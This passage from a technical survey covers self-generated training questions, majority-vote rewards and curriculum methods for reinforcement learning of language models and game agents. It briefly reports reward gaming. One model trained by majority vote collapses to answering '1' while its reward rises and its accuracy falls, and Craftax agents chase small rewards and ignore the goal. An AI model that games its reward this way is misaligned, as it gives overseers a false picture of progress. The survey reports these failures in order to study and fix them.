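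DiagEvo makes two main changes. First, a separate language model compares failed attempts with ones that match the key and notes recurring mistakes, such as forgetting to check that a solution lies in the allowed range. The writer then targets these mistakes in some of its questions. Second, the program discards any question where the leading answer has less than 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. With twelve answers, a vote of 5 to 4 fails this test and a vote of 6 to 3 passes.

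On the same round-5 questions, the first change raised the share of correct keys from 65% to 72%, and the second raised it to 75%. DiagEvo averaged 72.3% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero. Over nine maths and general benchmarks, it averaged 57.4%, compared with 53.8% for R-Zero and 52.8% for Absolute Zero. But DiagEvo also began to decline after round 5, and a quarter of its keys were wrong by then. The vote test can't detect a mistake that the solver makes consistently. Wei and colleagues also used 600 labelled questions to choose settings and decide which round's model to keep, so the method still used some human answers.

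GRPO can make weak majorities especially harmful. It usually divides each answer's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a share f of the answers matches the key, each matching answer gets a weight of

√((1 − f) / f)

This is 1.53 when three answers in ten match and 0.65 when seven do, so within R-Zero's range, an answer backed by the least reliable vote is reinforced more than twice as strongly as one backed by the most reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes this effect and proposes giving positive reward only when one answer is clearly ahead.

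The opposite danger is a solver that always agrees with itself. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained by majority vote, ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem. Its training reward rose from 1.35 to almost 2.0 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, the share of problems whose answer was 1. R-Zero's filter would discard such unanimous votes, which limits this particular collapse. The paper's own fix is to apply the reward only to the reasoning before the final answer, so that it doesn't directly reinforce the answer's words.

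Other methods use evidence beyond one model's votes. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for questions on which several variants of the solver disagree, though variants of one model may share the same mistakes. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses the vote only to propose an answer, then uses a proof check to decide whether to accept it. If the check is inconclusive, the method penalises the majority answer slightly and favours promising alternatives, because the solver would learn nothing if every answer received zero reward.

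### Choosing problems that already have answers

When the problems already exist and have trusted answers, p is a true success rate and the main task is choosing which ones to train on. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) applied learnability, the p(1 − p) score from the robot navigation experiments, to maths training in *LILO*. At each step, their method draws about four times as many problems as it needs, has the model try each one eight times, and trains it on those with the highest learnability.

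Foster and colleagues argue that the improvement from one small training step can be no larger than p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the network. This limit implies that a model can't learn much from problems with low learnability, but not that it must learn much from problems with high learnability. GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the link, though they note that several groups got better results without that division.

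| Training method and problems | Accuracy without selection | Accuracy with selection | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The last column shows how much sooner the model matched the best accuracy reached without selection. The extra attempts lengthened each PPO step from 220 to 280 seconds, so the speedup in training time on MATH, a set of competition problems, was closer to 2 times than 2.5. VinePPO's steps took only 2.5% longer because it already samples many answers.

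Selection can't create new problems, and useful ones become harder to find as the model improves. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, the model trained with VinePPO was answering nearly 95% of the training problems correctly, so Foster and colleagues had to draw eight times as many problems as they needed, rather than four times as many.

*Frontier Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by using programs that generate puzzles, maths problems and graph problems from adjustable settings. It ranks settings by estimated regret, computed from answers GRPO has already sampled, and randomly alters the highest-ranked ones, as ACCEL does with mazes. Across five tasks, it outperformed training on a fixed set, on random settings and with other adaptive methods. Its advantage grew in long runs, where the other methods stopped improving. On the DICE task, it scored 71.8 against 33.3. However,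 someone has to write a generator for every kind of problem.

### Dreaming in Code: writing the environment

A language model can also write that generator. In Dreaming in Code, from Mitsides and colleagues, each program it writes can lay out a new world in the survival game Craftax every time the agent plays. The agent is a separate, ordinary reinforcement learning agent. The method uses success rates, not regret, and the language model receives them as information instead of training on them as a payoff. A new level comes about in four steps:

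1. The program picks a parent level that the agent solves at least half the time, and whose existing offspring, if any, the agent solves less than a quarter of the time. Among these, it favours levels with high learnability.
2. The language model reads a description of the parent, along with the agent's success rates there and in the full game, and describes a new level.
3. It turns the description into code.
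4. A short trial run removes programs that crash.

The rule in step 1 selects places where the curriculum has jumped too far, from a parent level the agent can manage to offspring it can't, so that the new level can fill the gap.

The game engine determines without error whether the agent has reached a level's goal, but the success rate can still be a poor measure of the level's difficulty. Craftax gives frequent small rewards for actions such as eating and collecting materials, and without a further incentive, agents pursued those rewards and ignored the goal. An easy level then looked as hard as an impossible one, so the language model adjusted the curriculum based on false information. Mitsides and colleagues fixed this by adding a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice the agent's average return in the full game.

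Agents trained this way had a 17% higher average return in the full game than those trained with the strongest competing method. They also won some late-game fights that agents trained with earlier methods never won. A fifth of their training took place in the full game, which kept them from adapting only to invented levels.

The trial run doesn't check that the goal is reachable, so impossible levels can enter training. These levels can't become parents, and they rank at the bottom for replay. The same is true of possible levels that the agent hasn't solved yet. For those, the method relies on the language model to write an easier level as a step towards them.
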